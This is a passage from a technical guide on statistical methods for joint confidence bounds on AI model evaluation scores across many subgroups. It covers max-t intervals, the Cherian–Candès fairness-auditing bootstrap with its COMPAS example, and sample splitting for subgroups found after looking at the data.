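The case for switching to max-t in larger samples is also weaker for subgroup means, because the means of disjoint, independent subgroups are uncorrelated. Differences between models, by contrast, are correlated because they share models and items.

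### How many items each method needs

For subgroup means, these thresholds apply to the smallest subgroup rather than the whole evaluation. Evalstats reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items, a limit that Arawjo describes as only loosely based on the simulations. Exact binomial intervals remain valid below that limit, but they are wide. Even with 15 items, a perfect score gives a lower limit of only 0.64 when the intervals cover 20 subgroups jointly.

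With 15 to 100 items, the evidence supports using Bonferroni or Šidák with a base interval designed for small samples. For 0/1 subgroup means, this base interval is the exact binomial interval, or Wilson if the accuracy is well away from 0 and 1. The normal approximation needs a few hundred items even for a single mean, according to Bowyer and colleagues.

Above that, the number of items is a poor guide unless the accuracy is also known. For a resampling method that corrects p-values, Arawjo makes an exception if any compared group has fewer than five observations of its rarer outcome. A count below five is also a sensible warning sign for max-t intervals. At an accuracy of 0.80, a 40-item subgroup has fewer than five wrong answers in 7.6% of runs, so in the 2,000-item evaluation this would happen to at least one of the ten small languages in 55% of runs. At an accuracy of 0.95, a subgroup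 needs about 180 items to have a 95% chance of at least five wrong answers. Five is only a minimum, since the normal intervals in the 2,000-item evaluation missed too often even with 32 expected wrong answers.

A valid interval may still be too wide to distinguish between prompts. In the support-ticket example, with 80 tickets instead of 20, evalstats ruled out the worst prompt in 97% of draws, along with about two of the other seven. This result may be optimistic for new tickets, because the 80 tickets are two-thirds of the 120 used to define the true scores.

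### When part of the estimate is treated as known

Joint coverage can also fail because a standard error leaves out one source of error, as in *Rich Insights from Cheap Signals* (Maia Polo, Nematzadeh and colleagues, 2026). The paper uses a few human labels and many labels from model judges to estimate how people would rate each model on each prompt. It first uses the judges' labels to fit a numerical profile of every model and prompt. It then holds those profiles fixed and fits a regression that predicts human ratings from them.

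Their simulations use ten models, 100 or 500 prompts and 20 judges. The family contains every combination of model and prompt, for a total of 1,000 or 5,000 estimands. Each judge labels every combination 8 to 64 times, while a human provides only 100, 250 or 500 labels in total. The researchers generated 100 datasets for each setting and computed max-t intervals by drawing normal vectors.

The simplest version, the plug-in interval, treats the first-stage profiles as exact. Its joint coverage reached 95% only with 100 prompts and 100 human labels, and it fell as the number of human labels grew. As a control, the researchers ran the second stage with the true profiles, which no real evaluator would have. This oracle had joint coverage of 0.94 to 0.98, so neither the size of the family nor the max-t critical value was to blame. (All the estimates depend on the same ten regression coefficients,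 which makes them highly correlated.)

More human labels make the coverage worse because they narrow the intervals without reducing the first-stage error. Suppose the second-stage standard error is 0.20 with 100 human labels, and first-stage errors in the profiles add an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.10. The total standard error is √(0.20² + 0.10²) = 0.224, so the plug-in standard error of 0.20 is 11% too small. With 500 labels, the second-stage standard error falls to 0.089 but the total falls only to 0.134, so the plug-in standard error is 33% too small.

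This lowers joint coverage much more than pointwise coverage. With those illustrative numbers, the coverage of one 95% interval would fall from 92% to 81%, and the joint coverage of 20 independent intervals from 87% to 40%. Maia Polo and colleagues also found that, with 500 prompts and 500 human labels, pointwise coverage was 0.85 to 0.92 but joint coverage was far below its target.

They correct for this with a bootstrap that repeats both stages. Each repetition draws new judge and human labels from the fitted model, refits the profiles and the regression, and recomputes every estimate. The spread of the estimates over 100 repetitions gives standard errors that include the first-stage error, and the max-t critical value comes from the same repetitions.

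With eight labels per judge and combination, the bootstrap raised joint coverage in five of six settings, from a range of 0.00 to 0.86 to a range of 0.90 to 0.99. The intervals became 1.4 to 1.6 times as wide. In the sixth setting, with 500 prompts and 500 human labels, joint coverage was still only 0.64. A bootstrap from a fitted model measures how much refitting changes the estimates, but it can understate the error if the fitted profiles are far from the true ones, as may have happened here.

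Using votes from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), Maia Polo and colleagues find Llama 3.3 70B significantly better than Gemini 2.5 Pro on about 7.8% of prompts. That figure comes from pointwise plug-in intervals fitted with all the human labels. The researchers warn that these intervals can cover the true value too rarely, so some of those prompts are probably false positives.

Intervals for subgroup means are also too narrow when an evaluator corrects the means for a judge's mistakes but treats the judge's error rates as known. In the earlier example with 100 human labels of each kind, the interval for a 160-item subgroup would be 79% of the correct width. With 1,600 items in the subgroup and no more human labels, the interval would be only 37% of the correct width.

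## Thousands of overlapping subgroups

An evaluator who crosses several attributes soon has more subgroups than items, and most subgroups are tiny. Suppose an evaluator spreads 2,000 items evenly over 20 languages, ten topics and five difficulty levels, and wants a bound on the score for every language, topic and level, and every combination of them. There are 1,385 such subgroups, and each item belongs to seven. Each difficulty level has 400 items, but each of the 1,000 combinations of all three attributes, such as hard chemistry questions in Swahili, has only two.

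Cherian and Candès (2024), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, developed a bootstrap method for such families. It produces a bound for every subgroup, however small, and the family can in theory be infinite. The evaluator needs only the model's scored outputs on data not used to train it.

The method's estimand is a disparity, the mean score of a group G minus a target:

ε(G) = μ_G − θ.

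The target θ can be a fixed requirement, such as an accuracy of 0.75, or a quantity the evaluator has to estimate, such as the model's overall mean or its mean on another group. The estimated disparity for subgroup G is ε̂(G) = x̄_G − θ̂. With θ = 0, the disparity is the subgroup's mean score. An error in an estimated target shifts every estimated disparity, so the method recomputes the target in each resample.

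The main version gives lower bounds, which is what an evaluator needs to show that accuracy is nowhere too low.

### Why the raw maximum fails

Bootstrapping the common margin described earlier, which comes from the largest raw error in the family, isn't valid with tiny groups. For the 20 languages, it only made the intervals wider than necessary.

If the true accuracy is 0.80 in all 1,000 combinations with two items each, about 40 of them will have two wrong answers, so the largest error in the family is almost certainly 80 points. The bootstrap cannot reproduce an error of that size. A group with two wrong answers scores zero in every resample that includes it, so its resampled error is always zero. The largest resampled errors come from groups with one right and one wrong answer, whose score can move from 0.5 to 0 or 1. The bootstrap margin is therefore 50 points, so the intervals for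 all 40 or so groups that scored zero miss the true accuracy.

Collecting more items would help if the groups stayed the same, but some families contain tiny groups however many items are collected. For example, if the subgroups are all possible ranges of a continuous quantity, such as age or text length, some range contains only a single item. Dividing by each group's standard error doesn't help either, because the standard error is often zero in a tiny group.

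### Weighting each error by the group's frequency

Cherian and Candès multiply each error by the group's frequency twice. Let p_G be the group's share of the population and p̂_G its share of the sample. Instead of the raw errors, they bootstrap the maximum of

p_G × p̂_G × (ε̂(G) − ε(G)).

A group's mean is unstable because it divides by the number of items in the group. Multiplying by p̂_G cancels that division and leaves a sum over the group divided by the size of the whole sample. The second factor does the same for the true disparity, which the bootstrap replaces with an estimate. Every term in the expression is then an average over all the items, which is stable even for a tiny group. In the example, an error of 80 points in a two-item group counts for a thousandth as much as a typical error of two points in a difficulty level, so it no longer matters that the bootstrap estimates it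 poorly.

The critical value comes from four steps:

1. Draw a new sample of the same size from the data, with replacement.
2. Compute each group's share p̂′_G and disparity ε̂′(G) in the new sample.
3. Record the largest value of p̂_G × p̂′_G × (ε̂′(G) − ε̂(G)).
4. Repeat many times and take the 1 − α quantile of the recorded values as t.

In a large sample, p_G and p̂_G are nearly equal, so with probability close to 1 − α every group satisfies p̂_G² × (ε̂(G) − ε(G)) ≤ t. Solving for the true disparity gives the lower bound

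ε_lb(G) = ε̂(G) − t / p̂_G².

This bound is valid but nearly useless for small groups. When a group has a quarter as many items, an ordinary margin doubles, but this bound's margin becomes 16 times as wide. Cherian and Candès found that the bound was informative only for the largest groups in their example.

### Rescaling the margins

To get more sensible widths, they divide each weighted error by a scaling factor ŝ(G) before taking the maximum in step 3. The bound becomes

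ε_lb(G) = ε̂(G) − t × ŝ(G) / p̂_G²

with

ŝ(G) = max(p̂_G, p_min)^(3/2) × [ p̂_G/(p̂_G + w₀) × σ̂_G + w₀/(p̂_G + w₀) × σ̂ ].

Here σ̂_G is the standard error of the group's disparity multiplied by √n_G to remove the effect of group size, and σ̂ is the standard deviation of all the scores together. The evaluator chooses p_min and w₀. For a two-sided interval, the evaluator bootstraps the absolute errors instead and extends the margin in both directions.

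For a group whose frequency is above the minimum p_min, the powers of p̂_G combine to give a margin of t√n × σ/√n_G, where σ stands for the expression in square brackets. This is an ordinary margin with critical value t√n. Below the minimum, the margin again grows with the inverse square of the frequency. With p_min = 0.01, the value that Cherian and Candès use, a group with 0.25% of the items gets a margin eight times as wide as the ordinary formula gives.

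The constant w₀ determines how much weight the method gives to each group's own standard deviation relative to the common one. The two get equal weight when a group's frequency equals w₀, and the common one gets more weight in smaller groups. Cherian and Candès found that estimating separate variances can harm coverage in small samples. They therefore recommend w₀ = ∞, which uses the common value for every group, unless adapting the widths to each group's variance is critical.

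Their recommendation also prevents a group with a perfect score from getting an interval of zero width, but it gives groups with unusually consistent scores wider margins than necessary. The joint guarantee still holds because t is computed from the maximum after scaling, so a different scaling factor only redistributes the width across groups. They call their formula one heuristic among many.

These are the margins for joint 95% lower bounds in the 2,000-item example, under the normal approximation and with a fixed target, p_min = 0.01 and w₀ = ∞:

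| Subgroup | Items | Before rescaling | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty level | 400 | 4.6 points | 6.9 points |
| Topic | 200 | 19 points | 9.8 points |
| Language | 100 | 74 points | 14 points |
| Topic at one level | 40 | over 100 points | 22 points |
| Language at one level | 20 | over 100 points | 31 points |
| Topic in one language | 10 | over 100 points | over 100 points |
| All three combined | 2 | over 100 points | over 100 points |

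Rescaling loosens the bounds for the largest groups and makes those for medium-sized groups usable. The bounds for the 1,200 smallest groups are too loose to provide any information about the model.

The rescaled bootstrap improves only slightly on simpler methods here. If the evaluator had decided in advance to drop every group with less than 1% of the items, 185 groups would remain, and Bonferroni's one-sided critical value for them would be 3.46. The rescaled bootstrap's critical value is about 3.45. Crossed categories overlap too little for the bootstrap to improve much on Bonferroni.

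If items are evenly spread along a numerical scale, the mean scores for two ranges that cover 20 and 21 equal steps, one inside the other, have a correlation of about 0.98. A family of such ranges contains many near-duplicates, but the Bonferroni correction widens the intervals as much as it would for the same number of unrelated subgroups.

### What the theorem guarantees

Cherian and Candès prove that, as the sample grows, the probability that every lower bound holds converges to 1 − α for both the original and the rescaled bounds. The items must be independent draws from one population, and the scores must be bounded, although finite variance is enough when the family is finite. Scores must also vary in at least one group. For clustered questions, the natural adaptation is to resample whole clusters, as in the max-t method, but the theorem as stated doesn't cover this.

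The remaining condition is that the family has finite Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of points such that, for every subset, some group in the family contains the points in that subset and none of the others in the set. Ranges on a line can pick out every subset of two points, but not of three, because a range that contains the outer two also contains the middle one. Their VC dimension is therefore two, even though there are infinitely many ranges. Any finite family has finite VC dimension, so the 1,385 crossed subgroups meet this condition.

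The condition rules out families of groups flexible enough to fit noise in the sample. If every possible set of inputs counted as a group, one group would consist of exactly the sampled inputs that the model got wrong. With continuous inputs, that group might make up 20% of the sample but have zero probability in the population, so its sample frequency would be useless as an estimate of its population probability.

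The theorem of Cherian and Candès keeps the family of subgroups fixed as the sample grows. It allows arbitrarily small groups in that family, but their bounds are very wide. The theorem of Chernozhukov and colleagues allows the number of subgroups to grow with the sample but requires that no single item have much influence on any subgroup's mean, which excludes tiny subgroups. Both results are asymptotic, so neither gives the coverage for a particular sample size.

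### Coverage in the simulations

Cherian and Candès measured that coverage in two experiments with known true values. The first audits a linear model's squared prediction errors over ranges of its input. The second audits a conformal predictor, which outputs a range of values that contains the true answer 90% of the time on average. Its success rate may be much lower for some inputs, so the audit puts a lower bound on the rate for every range of inputs with endpoints at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 5. There are 1,275 such ranges. (The paper gives this number for both experiments, but the endpoints it lists for the linear model allow only 55.)

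The nominal joint coverage was 90%. These are the measured figures, each from 200 simulated datasets with 500 resamples:

| Observations | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 | 1,600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model, before rescaling | 84% | 83% | 86% | 89.5% | 90.5% |
| Linear model, rescaled | 84% | 81% | 84.5% | 88.5% | 88% |
| Conformal predictor, rescaled | 81.5% | 87% | 84.5% | 86.5% | 91% |

Each figure has a standard error of two to three points, so the results at 1,600 observations are consistent with 90%, but those at 100 to 400 are not. The rescaled bounds average 84% at these smaller sizes, so at least one bound was wrong in about 16% of audits instead of 10%. Cherian and Candès describe the gap at small sample sizes as minimal, which understates it.

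The number of groups doesn't seem to be the cause, since coverage was about as low with 55 ranges as with 1,275. Tiny groups may be part of the cause, because at 100 observations a minimum frequency of 0.01 is a single observation, so rescaling treats every non-empty group as large. But they can't be the whole cause, because the original bounds, which depend almost entirely on the largest groups, also had low coverage. The most likely reason is that a sample that makes the model look good also makes the resampled errors too small, as happens with max-t intervals for accuracies near 1.

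Rescaling made the bounds far more informative. With 1,600 observations, the rescaled bounds confirmed that the linear model's error was below 0.5 in 74% of the ranges where this was true, compared with 38% for the original bounds. For the conformal predictor, even the rescaled bounds confirmed a success rate above 90% in only 5.5% of the ranges that had one. Many of those true rates were probably close to 90%, and a joint bound over 1,275 ranges can confirm only rates clearly above 90%.

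An evaluator can also use a related test that only certifies whether each group meets a preset limit. For some infinite families, including all ranges on a line, this test is much easier to compute. It also exceeded its nominal 10% error rate in small samples. When every group was close to the limit, it falsely certified at least one group in 12.5 to 17% of datasets with up to 800 observations.

In a larger illustration with the conformal predictor, the joint 95% bounds put the success rate at 80.2% or higher for every range of length 1 and at 83.0% or higher for every range of length 2. Auditing this family with 1,600 observations took less than seven seconds on a 2020 laptop.

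### Predictive value in COMPAS

COMPAS is a tool that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. Earlier work had found that it wrongly labelled Black defendants high-risk more often than white defendants. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that the tool was fair by another measure, positive predictive value, which here is the share of people labelled high-risk who reoffend within two years.

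Cherian and Candès first tested this reply on 2,525 Black and white defendants with scores of 5 or higher. They found, with 90% confidence, that a high-risk label was at least 1.87 percentage points more likely to be right for Black defendants than for white ones. This audit covers a single group, so it needs no joint correction.

Cherian and Candès then computed joint 90% intervals for 58 groups defined by race, sex and age, comparing each group's predictive value with that for white defendants. Younger male groups appeared to have higher predictive values than white defendants overall. They conclude that the intervals validate Northpointe's claim of parity for several Black subgroups, though not all.

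Parity is harder to establish than that suggests. An interval that contains zero may simply be wide, and the smallest of the 58 groups are likely to have wide ones. To show that a group's predictive value is within, say, five points of the target, the whole interval has to lie between −5 and +5. Their method supports such claims, because an evaluator can read any tolerance off joint intervals after seeing them. (For false positive rates, they instead flag groups with a weaker guarantee on the share of false flags.)

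### From groups to weightings

The same idea works if each item has a weight instead of being in or out of a group. A company expecting more long prompts could give them more weight and estimate how the model's mean score would change. Cherian and Candès bound the weighted disparity for an infinite family of smooth weightings, replacing p̂_G² in the earlier formula with the square of the average weight. For this family, finding the maximum in each resample means computing the largest eigenvalue of a matrix, which is fast.

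In the conformal predictor example, a smooth weighting approximated three separate ranges of the input. With 1,000 observations, the lower bound on the weighted success rate was 84.0%, and the bounds for all other weightings in the family held jointly with at least 90% confidence. The critical value also worked better in small samples than it did for groups. At 100 to 400 observations, it exceeded the largest error in 92 to 95.5% of simulated datasets, against a nominal 90%. However, the margin cannot practically be rescaled, so weightings concentrated on a few items get very wide bounds.

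### Using the bounds with a few hundred items

For an auditor with 100 to 400 items in total, the simulations suggest treating a nominal 90% guarantee as closer to 80 or 85%. A higher nominal level would help, but two experiments are too few to determine how much higher. A better check is to simulate data with the audit's own group sizes and plausible true scores, and count how often all the bounds hold.

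The auditor should also choose p_min by the number of items it implies. A frequency of 0.01 means 20 items in a sample of 2,000 but two in a sample of 200. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026), a study of clinical models, found that pointwise 95% intervals had 91.4% coverage with ten people per subgroup and 95.6% with 200. It warns against taking nominal error rates literally in very small subgroups.

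With 0/1 scores and a finite family, exact binomial limits with a Bonferroni correction are safer because they don't rely on large samples. With 1,385 one-sided limits, a perfect score on 40 items still gives a lower limit of 0.77. *Chiseling* (2025), a paper on subgroup selection, reports that there is no obvious finite-sample method for the means of nested regions with binary outcomes. Bonferroni is in fact valid there, but its limits are wider than necessary because it doesn't use the nesting.

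Sutariya and Petersen (2025) do something similar in *meval*, a toolbox for medical imaging. They call the Cherian–Candès approach rigorous but hard for practitioners to adopt because it departs from their usual workflow. Their toolbox lets the user set a minimum group size and a maximum number of crossed attributes. It reports Wilson intervals for accuracies and corrects its significance tests with a refinement of Bonferroni's method, but it doesn't correct the intervals, so they remain pointwise.

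### Later methods

Several newer papers try to improve on the bootstrap. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) argues that bootstrap intervals are unreliable for extremely small groups and proposes a test that adapts to group size. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) avoids resampling. Its method reweights the observed items until a group's disparity equals a candidate value, and rejects the candidate if this requires too much reweighting. In the paper's simulations, the method's coverage was closer to the nominal level than the bootstrap's, and it ran several orders of magnitude faster.

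But their theory doesn't extend to thousands of overlapping groups. It requires a finite family in which no group is vanishingly rare and no group's error can be calculated from the other groups' errors. A family containing women, men and everyone fails the last condition if all three have the same disparity. The joint region also has the same chi-squared critical value as Scheffé's method. For 58 groups at 95% confidence, individual intervals derived from that region would extend 8.8 standard errors on each side, compared with 3.3 for Bonferroni.

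The method also certifies a model as fair whenever the data fail to rule out zero disparity, so a model can pass because the auditor collected too little data. Under Cherian and Candès's rule, a group passes only if its bound meets the tolerance, so having less data makes certification harder.

A follow-up, *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026), replaces zero with a tolerance fixed in advance and declares a violation only when a group's lower bound exceeds it. The theory requires the target's estimation error to be negligible, so the method works better when the target is a fixed accuracy requirement than when it is an overall mean estimated from the same sample. For several groups at once, the method controls the expected share of flags that are false, but only if the groups are disjoint, and it doesn't provide joint intervals.

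*On the Tightness and Computational Tractability of Higher-Dimensional Confidence Sequences* (2026) constructs joint intervals for audits that continue as data arrive, and these intervals remain valid whenever the auditor chooses to stop. In a comparison of two models on the Adult dataset, it obtains an interval for the gain among women by dividing an interval for women's contribution to the average gain by an interval for the share of women. Like Cherian and Candès's weighting, this replaces an unstable subgroup mean with averages over the whole sample.

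Each audit of a fitted model described here covers only one version of that model. *Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness* (Rudoler, Asemota and Hooker, 2026) points out that such audits leave out the uncertainty a model inherits from its training data. Joint bounds for the current model therefore don't carry over to a version retrained on new data, even if the developer changes nothing else.

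## Sample splitting when the data choose the subgroups

The methods so far cover a family of subgroups that the evaluator names before seeing the scores. But analysts often find weak spots afterward, for example by reading the wrong answers, or fitting a decision tree to them, and noticing that the model fails on long questions about dates. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025) argues for such searches with classification models, on the hypothesis that recorded attributes such as age and sex miss the main causes of error and so show only small gaps. A joint guarantee would have to cover every subgroup that the search might have found, and nobody can list all of those in advance.

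Ordinary confidence intervals fail badly for subgroups selected by their scores. Suppose the analyst searches 1,000 subgroups with independent errors and the same true mean and standard error, then reports the five lowest scores. About 25 of the 1,000 estimates will fall more than 1.96 standard errors below the true mean. The five lowest are almost certain to be among them, in which case all five pointwise 95% intervals miss the true mean. A Bonferroni correction for five intervals raises the critical value to 2.58, but about four of the five still miss, because the correction needs to account for all 1,000 subgroups searched.

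### Choosing on one half, estimating on the other

Sample splitting uses one part of the data to choose the subgroups and a separate part to compute the intervals. The idea is old. Rinaldo and colleagues quote the statistician Barnard, who in 1974 called it "one of the most seriously neglected ideas in statistics". With an even split, it works like this:

1. Assign the test items at random to two halves.
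2. Search the first half by any means, without looking at the scores in the second.
3. Write down the chosen subgroups as rules that anyone can apply to a new item, and freeze the list.
4. Apply the rules to the second half and compute simultaneous intervals for the subgroups on the list, with Bonferroni or the max-t method.
5. Report every interval on the list.

The proof treats the first half as given. Once its scores are known, the list is fixed, just as if the evaluator had named those subgroups before the evaluation. The second half is independent of the first, so it is still a fresh random sample. For any first half, then,

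P( every interval on the list contains its mean | first half ) ≥ 1 − α.

Averaging over all the first halves that could have occurred gives

P( every interval on the list contains its mean ) = E[ P( … | first half ) ] ≥ 1 − α.

The argument does not depend on how many subgroups were searched or how the search was done. Rinaldo and colleagues value splitting for this reason, because real analysts plot the data, drop outliers and change their minds, and no formula describes that. However, the guarantee still depends on the accuracy of the intervals in step 4. If they rely on a normal approximation that fails at the sample size of the second half, splitting does not correct the error.

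The rules in step 3 have to apply to items outside the first half, so a rule can be "questions longer than 200 words" but not a list of the questions the model got wrong. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (2026), which uses trees to find patients for whom a clinical risk model is badly calibrated, warns that estimates for small subgroups may not reproduce across splits. It recommends checking how the pattern changes as the analyst raises the minimum subgroup size. An evaluator can do this on the first half before freezing the list of subgroups.

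If the target is benchmark accuracy, the items are fixed and only the answers vary. The evaluator can then split the repeated answers by run, using some runs to choose the subgroups and the others to compute the intervals, so every subgroup keeps all its items.

*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) uses splitting to audit models whose performance has dropped after deployment. The first stage learns one or a few candidate subgroups with a large drop, and the second stage tests only those on the remaining data. The auditor wants to know whether performance has dropped in any sufficiently large subgroup. A significant result answers that question, but a null result might only mean that the first stage picked the wrong subgroup.

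### What the split costs in width

An evaluator who can list all the candidate subgroups can instead compute simultaneous intervals for all of them on the full data and report whichever are interesting. Splitting the data in half multiplies each standard error by √2, but the critical value then has to account for only the subgroups on the frozen list.

Suppose the evaluator keeps five. In units of the full-data standard error, the margin after an even split is 2.58 × √2 = 3.64. Covering 1,000 candidates on the full data takes a critical value of 4.06, so splitting gives intervals that are 10% narrower. Covering 20 candidates takes only 3.02, so splitting makes the intervals 20% wider. The break-even point depends strongly on how many subgroups the evaluator keeps:

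| Subgroups kept | Margin after an even split, in full-data standard errors | Candidates at which splitting breaks even with Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.77 | about 9 |
| 5 | 3.64 | about 185 |
| 20 | 4.28 | about 2,600 |

If the candidate subgroups overlap heavily, as nested ranges of text length do, the max-t method lowers the full-data critical value and the break-even point rises. If nobody can list the candidates in a search, no break-even point exists, and splitting is often the only simple option.

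An uneven split can narrow the intervals. If the first part gets only 20% of the items, the margin for five subgroups is 2.58/√0.8 = 2.88, which is smaller than the full-data value even for 20 candidates. But a 40-item language would then contribute only eight items to the search, too few to give much evidence about which languages are weak.

Splitting also makes the normal approximation worse. After an even split, a subgroup of 40 has only 20 items left for its interval, and at an accuracy of 0.80 it has four expected wrong answers instead of eight. (If the attribute is known beforehand, as language is, the evaluator can split within each subgroup to keep exactly 20 items.) With exact binomial intervals, a perfect score on those 20 items gives a lower limit of 0.77 when the 5% is divided among five subgroups. A perfect score on all 40 items gives the same limit when the 5% is divided among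 1,000 candidates, so splitting no longer has the advantage it had under the normal approximation.

### Choosing with half the data

Splitting also makes the search for weak subgroups less accurate, which the width of an interval does not reflect. Suppose a model is tested on 20 languages with 100 items each, and its true accuracy is 0.65 in Swahili and 0.80 in the others. By the normal approximation, Swahili has the lowest score in about 93% of runs on the full data, but in only about 73% on half the data. In the remaining 27%, an evaluator who keeps only the lowest-scoring language computes a valid interval for a language whose true accuracy is 0.80.

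If the evaluator keeps a longer list, such as the five lowest languages, it includes Swahili about 94% of the time. But with 50 items left, Swahili's interval is wide. Its upper limit is typically 0.82, which doesn't rule out the 0.80 of the other languages. Joint intervals for all 20 languages on the full data would typically give Swahili an upper limit of 0.79.

Rinaldo and colleagues studied the same trade-off mathematically. They consider an analyst who has 2n observations for each of D unknown means, picks the largest observed mean, and wants an interval for its true value. Finding the lowest score is the same problem with the signs reversed. With splitting, the error in estimating the chosen mean is of order 1/√n, regardless of D. Without splitting, every estimator has a worst-case error of at least order √(log D / n). Simultaneous intervals that cover all D means also have widths of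 order √(log D / n), and the bound on their coverage error shrinks more slowly as n grows than the bound for splitting.

These results seem to favour splitting outright, but the two methods can be estimating different things. Let θ be the largest of the D true means. The error of the final estimate as an estimate of θ has two parts:

estimate − θ = (estimate − true mean of the chosen one) + (true mean of the chosen one − θ).

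Splitting keeps the first part small. The second part measures how far the chosen mean falls short of the best one, and it tends to be larger when only half the data are used to choose. Rinaldo and colleagues prove that no method, split or unsplit, can estimate θ with a worst-case squared error below 2 log D / n, where n here is the number of observations the method uses. Since splitting keeps the first part small, the second must sometimes be large. Their numerical example has 1,000 means, all but one of them zero, and 50 observations in each half. The split estimate of θ had a larger squared error than the unsplit one.

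So splitting suits the claim "the model scores below 0.75 on this subgroup" better than the claim "this is the model's worst subgroup".

To construct the intervals, they recommend bootstrapping the largest error among the k chosen parameters on the second half, or using a normal approximation with Bonferroni. The error in coverage depends on k, n and what the analyst estimates, but not on the number of candidates searched. In simulated regressions with 50 variables and small samples, intervals for regression coefficients had coverage of only 0.8 to 0.9, while intervals for the increase in prediction error from dropping a variable were accurate. That increase is an average of one number per observation, as a subgroup mean is, so the second result is the relevant one here. The warnings about accuracies near 0 or 1 still apply.

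Before looking at the second half of the data, the evaluator can check whether it is large enough to confirm a result from the first. *An Algorithm for Identifying Interpretable Subgroups With Elevated Treatment Effects* (2025) finds a rule on a training set, tests it on held-out data, and calculates the chance of success from the effect estimated in the training set and the expected number of held-out cases. Such calculations are optimistic because the training estimate comes from the same data used to choose the subgroup. If a model's true accuracy were 0.80 in all 20 languages, its lowest score with 50 items per language would be about 0.69, and the calculation would treat the eleven-point gap as real.

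### Another random split, another answer

Two evaluators with the same data can split it differently, choose different subgroups and publish different sets of valid intervals. Ritzwoller and Romano (2023), in *Reproducible Aggregation of Sample-Split Statistics*, use data on 390 candidates in Sierra Leone's parliamentary elections to show how much the split can matter. They apply cross-validation, which splits the data repeatedly into training and test parts, to choose which of 48 characteristics predict a candidate's support among party officials. Across random splits of the same data, the probability of choosing 14 characteristics and the probability of choosing none are both above 20%.

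An evaluator who tries 20 splits and publishes the most striking one has also used the second halves to choose the result, so the proof no longer applies. Fixing the random seed in advance prevents this, but the result still depends on an arbitrary choice of seed.

Ritzwoller and Romano's remedy is to average over many splits and stop when the remaining variation is small. The user sets a bound and an error rate, and a second run on the same data would then differ by more than the bound with probability approximately equal to the error rate. This works well for one well-defined quantity, such as an average treatment effect, but is awkward for discovered subgroups, because each split may yield a different one. Suppose 60% of splits yield Swahili, with a true mean of 0.70, and 40% yield hard chemistry questions, with a true mean of 0.60. The average over splits estimates 0.66, which is not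 the model's accuracy on either subgroup. *Chiseling* raises the same objection to repeated splitting.

Fava (2025), in *Training and Testing with Multiple Splits*, shows that the average across splits can be a sensible target when the first part of the data trains a predictive model. If two halves produce two models, their average error is the error of a procedure that picks one of the two predictions at random, which someone could actually use. Fava proves that such averages are approximately normal in large samples, provided the trained model converges to a limit as the data grow. The usual intervals may still have coverage below the stated level in some cases, including comparisons of two models, for which Fava develops a separate method. A search for weak subgroups can easily violate the convergence condition, because when several subgroups are almost equally weak, the choice between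 them may keep changing however much data the evaluator collects.

An evaluator can use several splits and keep it clear which subgroup each interval describes by reporting every discovered subgroup with its own interval. Suppose the evaluator fixes three splits in advance and allows each a third of the 5% error probability. By the union bound, all the intervals cover their true values with probability at least 95%. With five subgroups per split, the critical value is 2.94, compared with 2.58 for a single split, so the intervals are 14% wider. *Chiseling* takes a similar approach with tests, using splits that set aside 20%, 50% and 80% of the data for the search.

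Checking whether a weak spot reappears in both halves of many random splits offers much less protection than it seems to. León and Anderson (2026), in *Interpretable subgroup identification across survival and generalized-linear outcomes*, worked out what such a check amounts to in clinical trials, and the argument is easy to follow for a subgroup mean. In any even split, the two half-means lie at equal distances above and below the full mean x̄. Call that distance D. Over random splits, D behaves like a normal error with a standard deviation of about one standard error. Both halves fall below a threshold c exactly when |D| is less than c − x̄, which happens in a share

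2Φ( (c − x̄) / SE ) − 1

of splits, where Φ is the normal distribution function. This share reaches 90% exactly when x̄ is at least 1.645 standard errors below c. "It replicated in 90% of random splits" is therefore an ordinary one-sided test at the 5% level, computed the long way round, and it makes no allowance for the number of subgroups searched.

### Passages with questions in both halves

The proof requires independent halves. If four questions share a passage and the evaluator splits individual questions rather than whole passages, a confusing passage can lower the scores in both halves. Suppose each passage has two questions in each half and any two of its scores have a correlation of 0.3. The two half-means of a subgroup then have a correlation of 0.46. The search tends to select subgroups whose first-half scores were low by chance, and part of that error carries over to the second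 half. If the first-half mean was two standard errors too low, the second-half mean will be 0.92 standard errors too low on average. An interval with a nominal 1% error probability then misses the true mean in about 3% of cases, even if its standard error accounts for the clustering of questions by passage.

Evaluators should therefore keep each passage whole when they split the data, as they do when they resample it. Each part then has only half as many clusters, which can be a serious loss when a subgroup started with only ten passages.

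The halves also become dependent if the evaluator uses the same human-labeled calibration set to correct the judge's scores in both. The simplest solution is to search the first half with the judge's raw marks and save all the human labels for the second. If the judge's error rates are the same in every subgroup and it accepts correct answers more often than incorrect ones, the expected raw marks rank the subgroups in the same order as the true scores.

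### Using the second half again

If the analyst notices another weak subgroup while reading the second half's scores, the guarantee does not cover that subgroup. Reserving some error probability for a second round doesn't help, because the analyst would be using the same scores to choose the subgroup and to confirm that it is weak. The analyst needs new items or a third part of the data that was set aside at the start.

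A different problem arises when several teams reuse the same held-out half. Suppose 20 teams each freeze a list of subgroups without seeing that half, then use it to compute joint 95% intervals. Each team's guarantee still holds, and on average one team will have an interval that misses. *Data Reuse and the Long Shadow of Error* points out that sharing data leaves this average unchanged but makes the teams' errors more likely to occur together. If the errors were independent, the number of teams with a miss would have a variance of 0.95. If they coincided completely, the variance would be 19, with no team wrong in 95% of cases and all 20 wrong in the other 5%.

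Giving each team its own disjoint part removes the dependence, but someone has to track who used what, and each team gets only a twentieth of the data. The paper's alternative is for each team to draw its own random subsample without consulting the others. In an example about medical treatments compared with a shared control group, subsamples of 10√N from N observations allowed over three times as many comparisons as disjoint parts, while the variance of the number of errors stayed within 10% of its value under independence. The gain requires large datasets. If the held-out half has 1,000 items, each team would draw 316, and any two teams would share about 100 of them. Subsampling also doesn't correct for a team choosing its subgroups after reading another team's findings from the same data.

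### Shrinking a region without a fixed split

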